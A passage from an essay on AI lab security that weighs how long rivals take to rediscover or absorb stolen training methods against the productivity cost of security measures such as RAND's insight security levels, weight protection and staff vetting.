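But a thief can copy software exactly, whereas Park's alleged notes condensed hundreds of steps into 12 pages, and CXMT still had to tune physical machines to match them.

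Chipmakers also need to succeed more often than AI labs do. CXMT has to make good chips every day, and a yield of 25% wastes three-quarters of its output for as long as it lasts. An AI lab needs only one good model, which it can then copy at almost no cost. If one in four of a rival's training runs succeeded, it would need four attempts on average, and with enough chips it could make several at once. Poor skill would then raise the rival's costs more than it delayed the model. Making several attempts helps less if they all fail for the same reason, as attempts by the same team often do.

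Mistakes are also easier to undo in AI training than in chipmaking. Meta's engineers could go back to a saved version of their GPT-3 copy, but a chipmaker can't put back material etched off a wafer.

How much faster an AI rival could learn depends on when its mistakes show up. Suppose it has to learn four lessons, one after another. Missing skill would add about a month if each mistake showed up after a week, but a year if each showed up only at the end of a three-month run, which is longer than the nine-month limit from Amazon. The public training records are much closer to the first case. SmolLM3's storage problems appeared within hours and its random-seed bug after two days. However, both were on a small model, and frontier labs seldom publish their failures.

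## What the delay implies for security spending at AI labs

The claim that rivals catch up within months can support either less or more security spending, depending on how they catch up. A lab gains little by hiding insights that rivals would soon rediscover on their own. Hiding them is worth more if rivals can quickly absorb what they steal, because each theft then does more damage. The lead that secrecy protects is the time rivals would take to rediscover the insights minus the time they would take to absorb stolen ones.

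Tacit skill gives a lab some protection without any security spending. If a rival could find a method by itself in eight months, and its engineers would need seven months to get a stolen version working, stealing the method saves the rival only one month.

### When it pays to slow down

Suppose the same rival needs only two months to get the stolen method working. A theft would then bring it six months closer to the leader. Preventing the theft has a price, because researchers get less done when they can't discuss their work freely or use the tools they like. If strict security slows the lab by 10% for a year, the lab loses 1.2 months of progress (0.10 × 12). The security is worth having if

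cut in the chance of theft × months protected > months of progress lost.

Here the chance of a theft that year has to fall by more than 1.2 ÷ 6, or 20 percentage points, to justify the slowdown. A drop from 50% to 25% would be enough, but a drop from 50% to 40% would not.

Now suppose that rediscovery takes four months and absorbing stolen work takes three. Secrecy then delays the rival by only one month, so even if theft were otherwise certain and security prevented it completely, the security would cost more than it saved.

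| Rediscovery time | Absorption delay | Lead protected | Cut in the chance of theft that repays 1.2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2 months | 10 months | 12 points |
| 8 months | 2 months | 6 months | 20 points |
| 8 months | 5 months | 3 months | 40 points |
| 7.9 months | 5.5 months | 2.4 months | 50 points |
| 4 months | 3 months | 1 month | No cut is large enough |

The fourth row uses the middle estimates for copying a ten-month reasoning method. Both times in that row include a three-month training run, because the subtraction would be wrong if only one of them did. At the limit taken from Amazon, 12 months including the run, a theft would help only if the rival would otherwise need more than a year to find the method.

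Rediscovery time is probably harder to guess than the absorption delay, because a lab that has just found a method can't tell whether a competitor already has it. Alibaba previewed a reasoning model 11 weeks after OpenAI did, but nobody released one in the ten months before OpenAI's preview, when OpenAI already had the method.

The calculation also treats a month lost to security as equal to a month lost to theft, but the two can differ greatly for a single lab. A theft helps only the thief, while a slowdown lets every competitor that does its own research gain on the lab. A lab six weeks ahead of its nearest such competitor would lose most of that lead by slowing down for a year.

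*Situational Awareness* calls this a tragedy of the commons. Aschenbrenner argues there that a 10% slowdown might hurt one lab commercially, but that the country would be better off if every lab accepted it. The United States would still have an edge if its research ran at 90% of its speed, but would have none if everything were stolen instantly.

That comparison exaggerates the benefit of security. It assumes that theft is certain without the security and impossible with it, and that thieves can use what they take at once. If a rival needs eight months to rediscover the skill but two to absorb what it steals, a lab that suffers a theft keeps two months of its lead, or 25%. A lab that maintains perfect security for a year keeps 6.8 months, or 85%. This still favours security if theft is likely and the security works.

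Aschenbrenner also expects the government to impose strict security eventually, and thinks labs would lose less productivity by tightening gradually than by facing a sudden crackdown. This is convincing for secure buildings and staff vetting, which take years to set up, but less so for rules that hinder researchers every day, because adopting them early slows the lab for longer.

### Several secrets, and faster research

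Much of a lab's security costs the same however many secrets it protects. Suppose the lab in the table's last row has four insights, each of which would take a rival four months to find. If the rival can look for all four at once, it finds them in four months, and a thief who absorbs them together in three months gains one month, as before. But if each insight builds on the one before, finding all four takes 16 months, and the same thief gains 13 months. A smaller cut in the chance of theft, about 9 percentage points, would then justify a 10% slowdown.

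Most labs are probably somewhere between these cases. Amodei says labs regularly find improvements equivalent to having about 1.2 times the compute, which suggests many small, separate discoveries that rivals can look for in parallel. Rivals may also find a different trick that has the same effect.

A secret also stops protecting the lead once a better method replaces it. If a method would take eight months to rediscover but becomes obsolete after five, a thief who needs two months to learn it can use it for only three. An insight that stays useful for many generations of models doesn't necessarily give a longer lead, because the advantage ends when the rival finds it too. The lead grows only if having the insight early helps the lab find the next one.

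AI that speeds up research makes each month of lead worth more. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, is a doubling of the rate of AI progress that is plausibly due to automated research. If effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, a developer with a six-month lead has 3.9 times as much of it as its rival. If progress is twice as fast, two years' growth happens in one, a 225-fold increase, and the same lead gives the developer 15 times as much.

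But the slowdown also sets the lab back further. Losing 1.2 months sets it back by a factor of 1.3 at the old rate and 1.7 at the new one. Faster research therefore doesn't strengthen the case for security unless it also changes the two delays. If AI halved both delays, from eight and two months to four and one, protecting a secret would gain the lab only three months. To justify a 10% slowdown, security would then have to cut the chance of theft by 40 percentage points. The lab would probably also be finding secrets twice as fast, which could reduce the cut required.

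Some months of lead may be worth more than others. Aschenbrenner wants a lead of one to two years so that the leader can spend, for example, six extra months on safety research at the most dangerous point. A lead of one or two months would be too short for that. On this view, a theft that cuts a lead from eight months to two is especially harmful because it removes the time for that research.

### What RAND's five levels would cost a lab

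Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five cumulative *insight security levels*, each designed to stop attackers of a certain strength. Each level adds to an existing RAND scale for protecting model weights.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what changes for staff | Burden on the lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Very little | Minimal |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Teams share sensitive research only with those who need it | Minimal |
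| 3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Formal secrecy labels, no personal devices for research, monitoring for unusual behaviour | Noticeable |
| 4 | Leading state hacking groups in their standard operations | Strict rules on foreign travel, reporting of relationships, remote work only from approved places | Changes how the lab operates |
| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | No remote work on insights, possibly housing on site | Security takes priority over keeping work going |

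RAND's framework gives no percentages for these burdens. Suppose level 3 slows a lab by 2%, or 0.24 months a year. Level 3 would make up for that lost time if it cut the chance of theft by 4 percentage points when secrecy protects six months of lead, or by 24 points when secrecy protects only one month. Security that slows a lab only slightly is therefore worth having on almost any estimate of the absorption delay. The estimate matters much more when a lab is considering level 4 or 5.

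How much security a lab should buy also depends on the rival. A lab worried about a competing company could reasonably stop at level 3, which covers industrial espionage. Against a determined state, level 3 might hardly reduce the chance of theft. The lab would then have to weigh the full cost of level 4 or 5 against an uncertain benefit, since even level 5 only "could plausibly" stop a top-priority operation.

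The experts whom RAND consulted mostly agreed that strong security was necessary and would be expensive. They disagreed about whether the benefit was worth the cost in a particular organisation, which is the question that the secrecy calculation is meant to answer. They also disagreed about physical measures such as soundproof rooms. People from the intelligence world mostly thought these were essential against states, while some cybersecurity specialists doubted that they were worth the money.

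The framework's central principle is *compartmentalisation*, or dividing information so that few people have all of it. At level 5, nobody may belong to two of the most sensitive compartments. This is awkward in AI research, where people often need to combine ideas from different areas. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), a leader of a task force on the highest level of security, argued that the extreme compartments typical of secret government programmes would reduce AI labs' productivity too much.

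Compartments do limit how much tacit skill a departing employee can take to a rival, because someone who has worked on only one part of a recipe can't take the whole of it. The British scientists who returned from Los Alamos had incomplete knowledge for this reason.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that secure facilities, staff vetting and supplier checks can take years, and that security levels 4 and 5 may require government help. A lab therefore can't wait for better evidence about absorption and then immediately buy the level it needs. Planning costs much less than working under level 4, so a lab that is unsure could prepare the buildings and procedures before imposing the daily restrictions.

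### Weights, insights, logs and people

A rival that steals a model's weights and has enough chips can run the model almost immediately, without knowing how the lab trained it. If the rival was eight months behind, the theft saves it nearly eight months.

Weights are also easier to guard without slowing research. A lab can keep them on a few secure servers, whereas its insights are spread across code, messages, documents and people's memories. RAND's framework lets a lab choose security level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights, and the secrecy calculation often supports that combination. But a stolen insight can improve every model the rival trains afterwards, while a stolen model becomes outdated as the leader releases better ones and reveals only some of the methods used to make it.

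Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how important an insight is and how easily a lab can defend it. The central idea of the transformer was among the most important in the field, but a person could explain it in a conversation. A complete training pipeline may take tens of thousands of lines of code, so it is harder to remember or carry away.

Run logs and records of failures deserve more protection than their age suggests, because they shorten the absorption delay. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner uses an example from nuclear physics to show the value of a reference result. In 1940 Enrico Fermi measured how graphite absorbs neutrons, found that it could work in a reactor, and reluctantly agreed not to publish. The following year the German physicist Walther Bothe made the same measurement incorrectly. With nothing to check it against, the German project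 chose heavy water instead, which Aschenbrenner thinks doomed it. The project had other difficulties, so the error may not fully explain its failure. Still, a rival with stolen code but no logs would also lack a reference result to check against when its loss curve looked wrong.

Keeping the logs apart from the code would reduce the damage from a theft even if it did nothing to prevent one. Suppose the chance of losing the code is 50%, and a thief without the logs needs four months instead of two. The separation then saves the lab an average of one month of its lead (0.50 × 2), which would justify slowing its research by up to 8% for a year. The lab's own engineers and AI agents learn from old logs too, so locking them away completely could easily slow research by more than that.

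Experienced staff are the hardest asset to protect because they can resign. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, noted that researchers often carry algorithmic secrets in their heads from one company or country to another. They also take their practical skill with them, so a rival with the files and a few of the people who wrote them should face a much shorter delay than one with only the files. Aschenbrenner heard from friends that ByteDance emailed almost everyone named on Google's Gemini paper to offer them very senior jobs.

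If tacit skill is a large part of the absorption delay, spending on keeping staff may protect a lab's lead better than spending on guarding its files. Strict security could even weaken that lead by driving people out. Thiergart doubted that engineers would agree to move to data centres in the desert. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay on labs' internal models, recommends that companies survey their staff widely before deciding how to tighten security, and suggests counselling and flexible working for security teams.

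### Competing priorities

In 2024 Aschenbrenner argued that AI labs should protect their secret methods before their model weights. He thought stealing GPT-4's weights without the methods used to train them wouldn't help China much, but labs were already developing the methods they would use to build AGI. A thief could take those methods years before the AGI's weights existed. He still wanted labs to start work on protecting weights immediately, because he expected that work to take years.

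The argument for putting secrets first has weakened since then. OpenAI's agents now complete nearly half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that its staff give them, so a thief with a current model's weights would get a useful research assistant as well as a product. Aschenbrenner himself most feared a rival stealing the weights of an automated AI researcher. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* similarly argues for protecting unreleased models that labs use internally. A rival could use such a model for research, or distil it into smaller ones that need fewer chips. The article argues that companies can't defend these models against states without government help.

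Toner's testimony treats weights as the highest priority but warns against guarding any one asset at the expense of the rest. Thieves have already gone after several kinds:

- In 2023 an intruder took information about OpenAI's technology from its internal messages.
- In January 2026 a court convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google employee, of stealing confidential information, much of it about AI chips.
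- In April 2026 hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading labs.

These cases show that theft happens, but not that any thief trained a better model with what it took. Toner worried most that politicians would concentrate on distillation. A rival can't copy a whole model that way, and effort spent detecting it could be diverted from detecting hackers. Toner also pointed out that most of what the public needs to know about AI risks, such as the results of safety tests, has little overlap with trade secrets. A lab can therefore keep its recipes private without hiding its test results.

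Anthropic's *2028* (2026) recommends tightening chip controls, acting against distillation and exporting American AI, but it does not recommend a programme to protect labs' training code. It describes one future in which American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones by 2028, and another in which they are only a few months ahead. It attributes the difference mostly to whether the United States stops chip smuggling and distillation. Anthropic sells models that Chinese companies allegedly distil, so it would benefit from the policies it recommends.

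It argues that researchers need compute to discover better algorithms, so a country with more chips will also get ahead on algorithms. If that is right, a shortage of chips lengthens a rival's rediscovery time, but it also makes theft more attractive, because a thief can skip experiments it lacked the chips to run. Chip controls and secrecy therefore support each other. The well-resourced rival considered here already has the chips, so delaying it depends more on secrecy.

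Aschenbrenner thought export controls might triple Chinese labs' computing costs, at a cost to American investors of hundreds of billions of dollars, while American labs were leaking secrets worth just as much. His comparison makes spending on lab security look like a good investment, but it counts the full value of the secrets, without subtracting what Chinese labs would soon have found by themselves or allowing for the time they need to absorb the rest.

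Others think a lab loses little by being open. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek holds that a company's lasting advantage is its team, which would be true if rivals took nearly as long to absorb a published method as to rediscover it. Publishing can also bring a lab improvements from others, as when ByteDance's team published its changes to DeepSeek's algorithm. However, DeepSeek was mostly catching up at the time, and a leader gives away more when it publishes.

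Aschenbrenner disputes the related view that the leader can let its secrets leak and stay ahead by moving faster. He argues that China might build larger clusters and be less cautious, so equal methods could be enough for it to win. His argument is strongest when the rival has plenty of chips. If such a rival absorbs new methods within a month or two, the leader can't count on speed alone to restore its lead.

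### What labs have done so far

OpenAI tightened its controls in 2025, according to several reports that draw on the *Financial Times*. It introduced "information tenting", which limits who can see sensitive algorithms and new products. Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI thinks it's being watched*, reports that OpenAI had restricted work on o1 to designated staff. McKay, in *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*, describes fingerprint scanners and computers that never connect to the internet. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), the company also vets staff more closely, and the security changes sped up after DeepSeek released R1.

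OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation, which fingerprint scanners don't prevent. The restrictions on o1 are more relevant to secrecy. They may have helped keep the reasoning method from competitors, but only until OpenAI released the preview. RAND's study gives reasoning models as an example of an idea outsiders can easily notice.

In October 2024, Anthropic planned to limit access to training techniques and *hyperparameters*, the settings engineers choose for a training run. The limits were part of ASL-3, its security standard for models that could give serious help with weapons of mass destruction. In May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders and insiders compromised by a state from the attackers ASL-3 had to stop, even though they are the people best placed to take both the model files and the skill to use them.

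The 2026 version of the policy recommends protecting weights at roughly level 4 on RAND's scale once AI can automate research, but only as a standard for the whole industry. Anthropic won't commit to it alone because it fears that the least careful developers would then set the pace. Aschenbrenner described the same commons problem, but he wanted labs to accept the slowdown together, while Anthropic is planning for the case in which they don't. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic also dropped its commitment to pause development if it couldn't meet the required standard, but didn't weaken any protections already in place.

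Outsiders think labs' security has improved slowly. In May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most leading labs were finishing level 2 on the weights scale and moving into level 3, with some much lower. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts them at about level 3 a year later. Both estimates are informal, and neither measures how well labs protect their recipes. The essay also lists recent lapses at Anthropic. An unauthorised group got access to Mythos Preview on the day of its limited release, and the company accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, its coding tool. Neither incident is known to have revealed a training recipe.

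Labs cooperate more on distillation than on theft. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google share information about suspected distillation attempts through the Frontier Model Forum, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). Toner said that company lawyers advise limiting even this sharing, for fear of breaking competition law, and asked the Justice Department for clearer guidance. Without it, labs may find it legally risky to share the cost of security with competitors. State employment laws may also discourage labs from vetting and monitoring staff closely enough to seriously counter insider threats.

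Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) sets a July 2027 target for major improvements to the security of its internal systems. The company also wants to have central records of all its critical AI development by January 2027, which AI would search for signs of theft or sabotage. These records should make theft easier to detect, but they would also put in one place much of the history a rival would need to understand and use a training recipe. They would therefore need stronger protection than ordinary logs.

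Anthropic is also testing how much extreme security would slow its work. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) describes a plan for a small imitation of a secure research environment, with isolated networks and limited remote connections. In May the company doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototype environments and was running real workloads in them to measure the lost productivity, though it had put little effort into their physical security. It hasn't published a figure for the slowdown, so the 10% in the secrecy calculation remains an assumption.
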